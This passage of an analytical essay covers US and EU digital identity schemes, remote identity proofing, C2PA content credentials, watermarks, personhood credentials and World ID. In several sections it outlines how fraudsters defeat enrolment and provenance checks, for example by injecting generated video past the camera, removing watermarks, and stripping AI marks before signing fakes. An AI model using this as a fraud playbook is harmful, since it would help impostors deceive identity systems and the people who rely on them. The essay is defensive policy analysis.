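The United States has no national identity card. States issue driving licences, the State Department issues passports, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, a service for signing in to government websites. Login.gov had more than 100 million accounts by the end of 2025, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025).

On 31 August 2026, the White House budget director instructed federal agencies to offer Login.gov on public websites that require an account (Vought, 2026, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*). Agencies that need proof of identity must also use Login.gov's identity checks, unless they determine that Login.gov does not suit a particular service. They may keep other methods for groups such as young people and Americans abroad, who may have few official records.

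Three weeks later Login.gov expanded its use of mobile driving licences. The state motor-vehicle agency signs the licence data, the holder stores the data on a phone, and the verifier's software checks the signature. The EU is introducing digital wallets that work in a similar way. According to Login.gov's *New ID type* (2026), applicants who use a mobile licence no longer have to photograph a document or type in an address, and they can preview what they share.

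Few Americans have a mobile driver's licence so far. *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026) reports that 20 states and one territory offered them in March. About 71.5 million people could get one, and 8 million, or roughly 11%, had. For now, Login.gov accepts only licences in Google's or Samsung's wallet. In September five federal agencies said banks could use mobile licences to identify customers, although *Five agencies say banks may accept mobile driver's licenses* (Pape, 2026) asks whether banks can read them. In November NIST (2026) acknowledged that there were still few ways to use them. The same day it published its *Updated Draft Guidelines* (2026), which add advice on revocation and on the risk from quantum computers. The guidelines followed a project that included five of the ten largest US banks.

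Officials cite AI fraud as one of several reasons, but not the main one. Vought stresses cost, convenience and resistance to fraud, and complains that agencies pay repeatedly to verify the same person. GSA's statement welcoming the policy lists the same benefits and does not mention AI. GSA did cite AI when it announced support for mobile licences, saying that the cryptographic check adds protection against deepfakes and counterfeit documents. The trade press gives AI more weight. *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) presents work by NIST, Congress and the Treasury as a response to AI fraud and mass data breaches.

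NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for enrolment at three levels of assurance. The revision added controls against forged media, including deepfakes, but it treats AI as a tool that may make established frauds easier to commit or to repeat on a large scale, rather than as a separate kind of threat. This seems sensible, since impostors were applying for other people's benefits long before AI could generate faces.

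### How the weakness returns at enrolment

The main objection to public registries concerns how people enrol, which many now do from home. Applicants to Login.gov have often had to submit photos of an identity document and of themselves, according to FedScoop. Software captures the document, judges whether it is genuine and checks its details against official databases, according to Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing*. It also compares the selfie with the face on the document. Many such systems include a "liveness" check, which tries to establish that a living person is in front of the camera by asking for a movement or by analysing the picture alone.

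Judging the document photograph and the selfie is a form of inspection, so a society that adopted a registry because pictures had become unreliable would still rely on pictures to enrol people.

Attackers can submit a forged document, or a genuine one with a changed photograph. In a presentation attack, they hold something false up to the camera, such as a mask or a screen. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds a generated image or video straight into the checking software, so defences at the camera may never come into play, according to Security Magazine. Attackers can also use real data stolen from somebody else, and NIST lists automated attempts to enrol in large numbers. Voice checks are vulnerable too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and that voice verification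 systems have error rates of up to 23% against high-quality fakes.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products for remote identity checks at a laboratory in Maryland. It evaluated 16 systems that match a selfie to a document, using 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some systems failed as early as cropping the face out of the document. The same problem appeared in an earlier round, often with rotated pictures. The better systems in that round performed consistently across types of phone and demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation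 for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

Liveness detection results varied widely between products, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* ranks the technology above document checking but far below face matching. This is a problem for remote enrolment because face matching tests whether two pictures show the same person, which helps little if the attacker supplied both. Remote enrolment has to rely on the two weaker technologies to establish whether the document and the live face are genuine.

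These results may also overstate how well the products work. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department was extending the programme to explicitly target generated documents and deepfakes. Good scores against masks and screens would be little evidence that a product can detect an injected video. But an agency need not rely on one product, and it can also check information that a picture does not contain, such as the history of a phone number.

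### Ten million applications

Suppose a registry receives 10 million applications, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its checks catch 95% of the fraud and wrongly reject 2% of honest people. At these invented rates, a system that seems accurate would accept 500 fraudulent applications and reject 199,800 honest ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
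| Honest applications | 9,790,200 | 199,800 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 9,790,700 | 209,300 | 10,000,000 |

The registry gains 500 false entries and turns away 199,800 honest people, about 21 for each fraudster it stops. Only one accepted entry in about 19,600 is false, so the list as a whole is very reliable. But while a viewer who misjudges a fake clip is wrong about one clip, an impostor in the registry gets a credential that passes every later check until somebody notices and revokes it. The impostor could use it to sign any number of fake recordings as an apparently real witness.

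Allowing second attempts helps honest people but also lets in more fraudsters. If everyone may try twice and the two results are independent, the number of honest people rejected falls from 199,800 to about 4,000. False entries rise from 500 to 975, because each fraudster now has a 9.75% chance of getting in. After 20 independent attempts the chance would be 64%. In reality the results would not be independent. Somebody with an old phone or a damaged licence would probably fail again for the same reason, so fewer honest people would benefit than this calculation suggests, while a fraudster can change the picture between attempts.

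Making fakes easier to generate mainly increases the number of fraudulent applications. If these rose from 10,000 to 100,000 and the checks stayed the same, the registry would admit 5,000 impostors instead of 500. It would reject the same number of honest applicants as before, so staff who tracked only those rejections would not notice the problem.

### Safer enrolment and its costs

One response to false enrolment is to enrol people in person. An official who controls the camera and handles the document makes an injection attack very difficult. GSA has planned identity checks at post offices for passport holders. Officials can still misjudge a face or take a bribe, and applicants lose time and may have to travel far.

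Sending only rejected applicants to a counter takes far less staff time than seeing everyone. At 15 minutes each, the 209,300 people in the example would need about 52,000 hours, or 30 full-time staff for a year, while all 10 million would need about 1,430 staff. But seeing only rejected applicants mostly helps honest people who were wrongly rejected, because the 500 impostors who passed the remote checks never go to a counter. To catch more of them, the registry would have to tighten the remote checks. If stricter settings caught 99% of fraud and rejected 10% of honest people, false entries would drop to 100, but about a million people would have to visit a counter.

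Passport chips remove the need to photograph the document. The applicant holds the passport against a phone, which reads the holder's details and portrait from the chip. Software then checks the issuing country's digital signature on them. A forger cannot change the portrait without invalidating the signature, and many chips also let the software check that they are not copies. The software must still compare the portrait with a live face, so liveness detection remains a weak point. If the passport office accepted a doctored photograph, the signature on it will still be valid. The method also has limited coverage, since only about half of Americans hold a passport, according to GSA.

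A mobile licence has a similar gap. Its holder can use it to apply to Login.gov instead of photographing a document, but first has to put the licence on the phone. That step commonly involves photographing the card and recording one's face, which the state agency then checks. The agency has an advantage over an ordinary verifier because it took the original photograph and can compare the new image with it.

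Checking against the source record extends that advantage to other registries. Login.gov now compares passport details with the State Department's records. This exposes an invented passport number or an altered date of birth, but not details stolen in a data breach, which will match. Mistakes in the source record also carry over, so a person whose name the passport office misspelt may fail checks elsewhere. The check requires a link between agencies, through which the source agency can learn where people are applying. Login.gov can also post a code to the applicant's address, which stops a thief who has only the data, but the applicant has to wait for the letter and needs a reliable address.

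These burdens are easiest to manage for a short list. A country could enrol its ministers, governors and mayors in person, with a second official confirming each appointment, much as American states review the county offices that may send emergency alerts. Such a list would have covered Prokudin, but not a passer-by whose phone video is the only record of an event, since officials cannot enrol every potential witness in advance.

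## The case for signed media and industry trust lists

Officials cannot enrol every passer-by who might film a fire, but a phone maker can put a signing key in every phone it sells. The registry then lists products instead of people, so the passer-by does not need to apply. This is the main attraction of the approach taken by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group that writes the signing standard of the same name. A camera, phone or AI generator signs each file as it makes it, editing programs sign their changes, and anyone with a checking tool can read the record.

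Signing also avoids the race between generators and detectors. Developers have to retrain detectors as generators improve, but a better generator does not help a forger who lacks the signing key. Young and colleagues call a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection when somebody claims that a real picture is fake. If they are right, signing would reduce the liar's dividend, since a politician who dismissed a signed video would have to explain how the camera came to sign it. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese article on disinformation in Ukraine, says that people first expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that its purpose is increasingly to prove that real footage is real.

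### From the shutter to the label

Suppose a press photographer in Kherson takes a picture with a camera that follows the standard. The camera's software first writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. These can cover the device, the time and place, any edits, and any other files used to make the picture, according to *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025). One assertion contains a hash of the image.

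The software then lists the assertions in a single claim, which also identifies the tool that made it, and signs the claim with the camera's secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, publicly called a Content Credential, which is normally embedded in the file. If somebody changes the image, it no longer matches the hash, and if they change the hash to fit, the signature check fails.

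When the photographer crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest with a new hash and its own signature. The program records the original as an "ingredient" and can include the original's manifest, so a viewer may be able to see what the crop removed. C2PA's *FAQs* caution that fully checking an ingredient requires the ingredient's own data. Without that data, a viewer learns only that the editing program checked the original at the time of the edit.

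The signature comes with a certificate, issued by a certificate authority, that ties the key to a product. The viewer's tool recalculates the hash, tests the signature and follows the chain of certificates to an authority on its trust list. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that does this on the device in under half a second for a 12-megapixel image. The app shows green for a valid manifest from a listed authority, purple for signs of AI generation, red for a hash or certificate chain that fails, and orange for an expired certificate, a missing manifest or a file it cannot read.

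None of this identifies the photographer. C2PA's core standard leaves out people's identities to protect their privacy. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, has written an extension that lets a person or organisation add a second signature. A news organisation can sign with its own certificate. For an individual, a platform can check social media accounts or an identity document and sign on the person's behalf. The second signature matters most for official announcements. A camera's signature on a video of Prokudin would be evidence that a camera had recorded it, but a viewer would need the administration's signature to know that his office had issued it.

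Governments have begun to use the format. In October 2026 the British government started a trial on some of its digital content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. People can confirm that an item came from an official channel by putting it through a free tool, and the government suggests Adobe's. The state vouches for its own content but relies on industry software and standards to do so.

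### Watermarks and fingerprints

A screenshot of a file does not include its manifest, and some social networks remove the manifest when users upload a file. C2PA therefore allows two ways of recovering a lost manifest, provided somebody has kept a copy.

A hidden watermark is a pattern of changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice. It can carry a reference number that leads to the stored manifest, and it survives most ordinary processing. Detection is probabilistic, so a detector sometimes misses a watermark or finds one that isn't there. If a detector is open to everyone, attackers can experiment with it until they learn to remove or forge the mark, but if its owner restricts access, the public can't check recordings for themselves. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly, with little damage to the picture or sound.

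A fingerprint is a different kind of hash, which stays the same or nearly the same after small changes to the picture. The owner keeps fingerprints in a database and looks for close matches. This method adds nothing to the file, so an attacker has nothing to remove. However, two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and attackers can create such pairs on purpose, so somebody has to review the matches. The database is also expensive to maintain. Young and colleagues think fingerprints are useful to forensic investigators but cannot give the public a high-confidence answer.

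Both methods also give up some privacy. A phone can check a manifest inside the file without contacting anyone, but to follow a watermark or fingerprint it has to contact the database's operator. When Origin Lens finds no manifest, it automatically sends the picture to an outside service to look for a watermark. The operator of such a service could learn which pictures people doubt.

### Who decides which cameras count

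A checking tool needs a trust list to tell a camera maker's key from a forger's. C2PA's trust list names certificate authorities, which may issue certificates only to products that C2PA has approved and put on a separate public list. A signature from an unapproved camera or program therefore fails the check, even if the signer is honest.

C2PA (2025) compares this with the lists that web browsers and document software have used for decades, though web certificate authorities have had some serious failures. C2PA's own list is much newer. Its specification provided for one in January 2024, but for more than a year tools used an interim list that the group maintained internally. The conformance programme, a formal approval process, opened in June 2025, and C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Its public Verify site was still using the frozen list when the Content Authenticity Initiative's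 *Trust lists* described the change.

To get a product on C2PA's list, a company submits an expression of interest, signs a legal agreement and explains how the product creates and stores keys and prevents their misuse. C2PA staff assess the evidence and add the product to the list. The company can then buy certificates from an approved authority, which may require proof that the request comes from an unmodified copy of the product. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* lists two security levels, the second of which requires stricter protection of the key. Each certificate records the level that applies to it. C2PA can revoke an entry.

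At first, the assessment relied on what companies said about themselves. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises a talk in which Scott Perry, a consultant who helped design the programme, said "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Perry and Scouten's plan of November 2025 tentatively scheduled independent assessment and four security levels for the second quarter of 2026. Until independent assessors take over, an entry on the list partly reflects the applicant's own account of its security.

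C2PA's steering committee governs the programme, and a task force runs it. Perry described the group in May 2025 as all the major technology companies except Apple. Microsoft was a co-founder, and Sony has sat on the steering committee since 2022 and was co-chair in December 2026, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution* page. Companies that need approval for their products therefore help to set the conditions for approval. They have reason to be strict, because one careless member would damage the reputation of every signature. They also have reason to set conditions that suit large companies. A small developer whose editing program runs on ordinary computers, where users can modify the code, would find it hard to protect a key to the higher level.

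The legal agreements provide for mediation and settling disputes, but they are between C2PA and companies, so a photographer whose camera loses its approval is not a party to them. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon describe the result as a system in which certified authorities decide whether a signal of trust is valid. Supporters at the Content Authenticity Initiative instead compare it with the certification of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The comparison is fair for the technical testing, but unlike an uncertified headset, which affects only its owner, an uncertified camera can make other people doubt what its owner witnessed.

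C2PA's power has some limits. Each tool can keep its own copy of the list and check files without reporting to anyone, much as American broadcasters check emergency alerts. C2PA requires every checking tool to recognise its list but lets developers add other authorities for special purposes. The Ukrainian government, for instance, could run an authority for its regional administrations and have a national app accept it. Foreign viewers would still see those signatures as unknown unless the developers of their own tools also added the authority.

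### Microsoft's study

Young and colleagues tested how far a viewer could rely on these methods together. They took the most favourable case, a file that a secure cloud service had generated, signed, watermarked and fingerprinted, and listed what a checker might find after ordinary handling, errors or attacks. They identified 60 combinations of results, 20 of which justified high confidence. In all 20, the file either still contained a valid manifest that matched it or had a watermark that led to a matching stored manifest.

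Both routes require an exact copy of the signed file. If a messaging service compresses a video, the hash no longer matches, and the watermark can show only that the clip probably came from a signed one. Somebody could also have changed a few important seconds. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show no result in such cases, which would include many clips that people receive on their phones. Platforms could avoid the problem by checking the original at upload and signing the compressed version themselves.

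None of the three methods was foolproof, and the researchers expect states and organised criminals to be able to defeat them all. They also concluded that a conventional offline device cannot give high-confidence results. In a data centre, administrators protect the signing software from outsiders, but on a personal computer the possible attacker is often the owner, who can replace any program. Special chips can stop the owner copying the signing key but do much less to stop an unauthorised program using it. Phones are safer because their operating systems isolate programs and can detect tampering, and some expensive cameras have protected chips.

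This seriously limits what signing can promise a passer-by. People who film a battle or a police shooting may have no internet connection or expensive equipment, and Young and colleagues acknowledge a growing need for secure signing that works where internet access is unreliable. The study is more credible on this point because Microsoft promotes the standard. However, its conclusion about data centres also suits companies that, like Microsoft, sign media in their own data centres.

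The researchers also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, and viewers who see only an "AI" label dismiss the whole scene. Stronger cryptography would not help because every signature is valid. A display that showed the original and marked the altered area would let viewers judge how much the change mattered.

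In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from a generated picture and signs it with an approved device or a stolen key so that it passes as a camera's photograph. The viewer's protection then depends on how quickly the list's operators learn of the problem and withdraw the certificate.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

In September 2025, soon after it introduced signing on its Z6 III camera, Nikon had to revoke the certificates it had issued. A user had found that the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines pictures, could include an image the camera had not taken, and that the camera signed the result as its own photograph. Nikon also suspended its authenticity service, which was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

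In the Nikon case, the forger did not need to steal a key, because the camera's ordinary software used the key to sign the wrong picture. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* nevertheless presents the episode as a failure to manage keys in hardware. The case also contradicts the claim in C2PA's *FAQs* that faking a Content Credential would require breaking modern cryptography.

The response protected viewers from later fakes, but it also left honest owners of the camera unable to sign their pictures for at least 11 months. Pictures from before the withdrawal are harder to deal with. C2PA recommends that signing tools obtain a time-stamp from an independent service, so that a checker can confirm that the certificate was valid when the tool signed the file. An old photograph then remains verifiable even if the certificate later expires or its issuer revokes it, but a fake with a time-stamp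 from before the revocation also passes. A checking tool could reject every picture from the affected cameras, but it would also discard genuine evidence.

Such failures do the most damage while few people sign. Suppose again that 50 of every 1,000 clips are fake, and that 1% of the 950 genuine clips have valid signatures, an average of 9.5 clips. If forgers signed 1% of their fakes, they would add 0.5 signed clips, and 5% of all signed clips would be fake. Fakes also make up 5% of all clips, so a signature would be no evidence that a clip is genuine. If half of the genuine clips were signed, fakes would make up only about 0.1% of signed clips.

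Even a camera that works as designed can produce a misleading photo if somebody points it at a generated picture on a screen. Sony's cameras can record depth information that distinguishes a real scene from a flat screen. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now buy licences to share this proof. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images, so it could not have helped with a video of Prokudin.

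### Laws that push adoption

Some governments now require companies to record provenance, mostly for AI-generated media. The table is based on the timetable that Young and colleagues gave in January 2026.

| Start | Place | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | South Korea | Generative AI services | Tell users clearly when realistic voices, images or videos come from AI |
| August 2026 | European Union | Providers of generative AI | Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-generated |
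| August 2026 | California | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden label in output, offer a visible one and publish a detection tool |
| January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect and keep standard provenance data, as far as feasible, and show it to users |
| January 2027 | California | Sites that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the required labels |
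| January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option of embedding provenance data |

The European rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It was already changing products by August 2026, when *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) attributed Anthropic's watermarking of AI-generated text to the EU's rules. The Californian rules come from the state's AI Transparency Act.

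The Californian duty on platforms could help signed media most, because uploading is one of the main ways a file loses its manifest. But the law covers provenance data that follows any widely adopted standard, and Young and colleagues warn that platforms may therefore show users ordinary camera metadata, which anyone can edit. They also object to the requirement that AI labels be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, because beginners can remove visible marks and experts can remove hidden ones.

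Labelling AI output does little to stop a determined forger, who can use an open-source model that adds no label, so the case for signed media depends mainly on signing genuine recordings. Of these laws, only California's rule for 2028 deals directly with cameras, and it will let users choose whether to sign.

### Genuine footage without a signature

Critics fear that people will distrust genuine recordings because they are unsigned. Kaye and Dixon note that the absence of C2PA data can lower trust in a file. Erokhin and Komendantova (2026), in *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes*, stress that a missing record does not prove manipulation. They are right, but a missing record may still be evidence of manipulation, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many people sign their recordings. The table assumes that 50 clips in 1,000 are fake and that no forger obtains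 a signature.

| Genuine clips with a signature | Unsigned genuine clips | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 941 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 84% |

While few people sign their recordings, a missing signature is almost no reason for suspicion. If nearly everyone signed, suspecting unsigned recordings would be reasonable on average, but the suspicion would fall on every witness without a signing device. Wider adoption of the standard would therefore do these witnesses more harm.

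Young and colleagues reply that tools should show the public only high-confidence results, so a valid signature would get a label and an unsigned clip would get no warning. A tool would then not present an old phone's video as doubtful, as the orange signal in Origin Lens might. But viewers could still notice that the label is missing. The researchers foresee this, and suggest that tools may eventually have to explain when they cannot establish a file's provenance. Their example is footage of atrocities, which would then need other evidence.

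Some people will leave recordings unsigned on purpose. Masnick relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary maker installs editing software that supports C2PA and gives her name, email address and country. She later wants to send a reporter footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, and the record in the file could expose her. The Creator Assertions Working Group has discussed giving each file its own key, which the creator would keep private. The creator could later prove that she made one file without revealing which others were hers. The idea was still a proposal in November 2025, and it would not remove details that the software had added.

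The table's average also hides large differences between sources. As in the Kherson example, a missing signature is a strong warning only when the source signs everything. A checking tool would therefore need data on a clip's purported source and on whether that source always signs. C2PA's trust lists cover certificate authorities and products, so they cannot supply that information.

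## The case for credentials checked without a central database

C2PA's core standard leaves out people's names, which protects witnesses. But a viewer who knows only that a camera made a video cannot tell whether a local resident or an enemy soldier filmed it. Some cryptographers and identity specialists think people can prove facts like these about themselves without giving their names. An issuer would sign facts about a person, who would keep them on a phone. Anyone could then check one of those facts without contacting the issuer, so no central service would learn who had proved what to whom.

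### One credential from each of several issuers

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that people will need a way to show websites that they are human, because AI systems are becoming hard to tell from people online. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. The design assumes that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break strong cryptography. The issuer therefore checks for evidence of something that happened offline, such as the steps an applicant took to get a passport, and cryptography protects the credential after that. The assumption about cryptography looks less safe now that AI models have found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet.

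Adler and colleagues set two requirements. The first is that each issuer gives an eligible person at most one credential, and either makes it expire or checks periodically that the same person still holds it. The second, unlinkability, is that each website knows the holder by a separate pseudonym, and neither the websites nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

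Limiting how often each credential can be used is meant to stop one person from posing as many. In 2017, a US agency's consultation on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, received nearly 18 million comments generated by bots. If the agency had accepted only one comment per credential, whoever ran the bots would have needed the credentials of millions of people.

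A single worldwide issuer would best enforce a limit on credentials per person, but it would hold a great deal of power, and anyone who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. If people could get as many credentials as they liked, no issuer would have much power, but the limit would disappear. Adler and colleagues prefer a few competing issuers, each giving one credential per person. Suppose a forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential. Somebody who wants 10,000 fake accounts then needs credentials from at least 3,334 people. If the forum accepted 100 issuers, 100 people would be enough, so the number of issuers has to stay fairly small.

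Two of the three lead authors worked at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, a personhood system that scans people's eyes. The paper endorses no particular system, and its authors disagree about whether to rely on government documents, biometrics or people vouching for one another.

A personhood credential would do little about a single fake such as the Kherson clip. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot confirm that holders are using their own likeness, so it would show at most that a real person had posted the video. Credentials could make it harder for one person to spread the clip through hundreds of seemingly independent accounts. The researchers also suggest adding them to C2PA's signed records, so that creators could show a human was involved without giving their names. But real people also make fakes, and a newsroom would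 usually want to know more about the witness.

### A check without the issuer

Suppose a resident of the Kherson region wants to send a foreign newsroom a video of shelling and prove that she lives there without giving her name. If Ukraine issued credentials in the European Union's chosen formats, the process would resemble the one that *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (Rufini and Visconti, 2026) describes.

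She first installs a wallet, an app that stores credentials. Her phone creates a pair of keys inside a secure chip, which never releases the secret key. The app's provider confirms to the issuer that the key came from a genuine chip. The issuer checks who she is, then creates and signs a file containing her public key and a list of hashes, one for each fact about her, such as her name, date of birth and region.

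Before computing each hash, the issuer adds a long random number, called a salt, to the fact. Without the salt, a verifier could work out a hidden date of birth by hashing every possible date. A span of 110 years has only about 40,000 dates, so this would take a computer a fraction of a second. The wallet keeps the facts and their salts.

The newsroom now asks for her region and sends a fresh random number. The wallet shows her the request, and if she agrees, it sends the signed list of hashes, her region and its salt. The phone also signs the newsroom's number with the secret key, which shows that she holds the phone the issuer made the credential for, not just a copy of somebody's file.

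The newsroom's software computes the hash of the region and salt and looks for it in the list. It then checks the issuer's signature against a trust list of recognised issuers, and the phone's signature against the public key in the file. If all three checks succeed, the newsroom knows that a recognised issuer recorded this phone's holder as living in the region, but it learns nothing about her name or age. The issuer takes no part in the check, whereas an online Aadhaar check sends a request to the central database every time. The EU's design requires face-to-face checks to work without an internet connection.

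Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential prove one fact from it without showing the rest, but a verifier can still refuse to serve anyone who does not reveal everything. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) therefore lists over-disclosure among the main risks of digital wallets.

### Proving a fact without showing the credential

The newsroom has received a signature, a list of hashes and a public key unique to the resident, but no name. If the resident used the same credential with a second newsroom, the two newsrooms could compare these values and conclude that they were dealing with the same person.

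A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A traditional illustration is a ring-shaped cave with a locked door at the far end. Someone who claims to have the key walks in by the left or right passage while the verifier looks away. The verifier then calls out which side she must come out of. With the key she can always do so, but without it she succeeds only if she happened to enter by that side. After 20 rounds, an impostor's chance of passing them all is about one in a million, and the verifier has never seen the key.

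Real proofs use arithmetic instead of the cave. In the version that Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer keeps a list of public keys, one for each person it has enrolled. The holder proves that she has a secret key matching one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one. Each proof is new, so two newsrooms could not compare proofs to tell whether they came from the same person.

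A website must still be able to detect when the same person tries to open a second account. The wallet therefore computes a code, known as a nullifier, from the holder's secret and the website's name. The code is always the same on that site, so the site can refuse the new account or enforce a ban. It is different on every other site, and no site can work out the secret from it.

Cryptographers first proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s, so the technique is old enough to trust in principle. It works only if the holder does not lend out the secret. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that people rented out their keys in Idena, a personhood system that enrolled users through tests they all took at the same time. Proofs made with a rented key are still valid, but the person using it is not the one who enrolled.

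### How linking returns

The EU deals with repeated signatures by giving each wallet a batch of copies of the same credential, each with its own key and signature. The wallet uses each copy once, so two verifiers cannot tell that they have dealt with the same person unless the facts she revealed show it. This also makes it harder for a verifier to confirm that an identity card and a degree certificate belong to one person, since nothing visible connects them.

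Issuing credentials in batches does not stop an issuer from helping a verifier identify someone. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), explains that an issuer could store every salt, hash, key and signature it puts into credentials. If a website later shared any one of these values with the issuer, the issuer could look up the person.

The danger is greater when the verifier is the general public. If the Kherson resident published a video with one of her single-use copies attached, anyone could read the copy's signature, including the issuer. A government could then identify the author of an embarrassing video without a newsroom's help. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore nearly essential for anonymous witnesses.

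Checking whether a credential has been revoked can also expose how it is used. Official definitions for the EU Digital Identity Wallet describe two kinds of list for verifiers, one of revoked credentials and one giving the status of every valid credential. If the verifier downloads a whole list, its publisher learns little. If it asks about one credential at a time, the publisher can learn where and when the holder is using it. *ShadowPath* (2026) is one attempt to let verifiers check a credential's status without exposing what they looked up. Issuers can also make credentials expire quickly so that revocation matters less, but the wallet then has to contact the issuer more often.

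Porcelli explains that EU rules applying from 24 December 2026 will also require a verifier to register and obtain a certificate before it can request anything from a wallet. This should help holders, because the wallet can identify who is asking. But it also creates an official list of permitted verifiers, which a small forum or a foreign newsroom may find difficult to join.

Porcelli proposes that one registered service check each person's wallet and issue a limited number of tokens. The service would sign the tokens "blind", without seeing their contents, so it could not recognise them when people used them on websites. The websites could check the tokens without registering. Porcelli concedes that the limit per person will hold only when wallets can restrict each person to one pseudonym at the service, which they cannot yet do. Even then, a website could see the visitor's network address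 and would have no assurance that the visitor wrote what they posted.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The EU's wallet is the largest attempt so far to offer whole populations credentials of this kind. A 2024 regulation obliges each of the 27 member states to offer residents at least one free wallet, though using it is optional. The wallet holds a digital version of the national identity card, and can also hold documents such as a driving licence, a disability certificate or a diploma, each signed by the body responsible for it. Official lists name the issuers and app providers that verifiers may trust.

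The regulation on the EUDI Wallet seems to guarantee that nobody can trace the wallet's users. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, quote its requirement that issuers not obtain data that allows transactions to be "tracked, linked or correlated". The regulation also requires the wallet to support techniques that ensure unlinkability.

The technical design does not completely fulfil that promise. According to Rufini and Visconti, the EU accepts in its framework that it cannot rule out an issuer and a verifier combining their records when credentials are based on salted hashes. The framework relies on organisational rules and audits to deter them. Moro (2026) finds that the EU has shown limited intent to adopt anonymous credentials, which would prevent this mathematically. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that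 the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

The critics appear to have the better reading of the law, which forbids issuers to obtain such data at all, whereas audits only discourage its misuse. How much this difference matters depends on who the issuer and verifier are. A university that issues diplomas has little reason to ask employers for the signatures they receive. The state, however, issues the identity credential and also runs many of the offices that will check it. Two departments could compare records without the holder noticing, so the holder would have to rely on the auditors.

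Changing the design is difficult partly because of limits in phone hardware. Rufini and Visconti report that the dedicated secure chips in Android phones support only a few standard cryptographic methods, and that one proposed privacy technique needs calculations that current chips do not allow. But the EU already prefers zero-knowledge proofs in a separate system for proving age online, which the European Commission wants member states to make available by the end of 2026. Although that system is much simpler because it proves only a single fact, it suggests that zero-knowledge proofs are practical for at least some uses of the wallet.

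Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide a wallet. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered one and that the rest would miss the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported on 2 December that Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, expected practically no country to meet it. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements, and Latvia had yet to finish its regulations and procurement. There is therefore almost no evidence about how issuers, verifiers and the public will behave once millions of people have a wallet, though there is plenty about its design.

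### World ID

World ID tests the same idea with a private issuer and without official documents. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, launched the project as Worldcoin and gave cryptocurrency to people who agreed to a scan. Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million verified people, up from 6 million in July 2024.

A person enrols at an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and both irises. The system compares the irises with those of people already enrolled, using a method meant to keep the iris data private, and issues a World ID if it finds no match. The holder can then give a website a zero-knowledge proof and a code specific to that site, so the site learns that the visitor is a distinct person without learning who they are. Nearly everyone has irises, but Adler and colleagues estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document.

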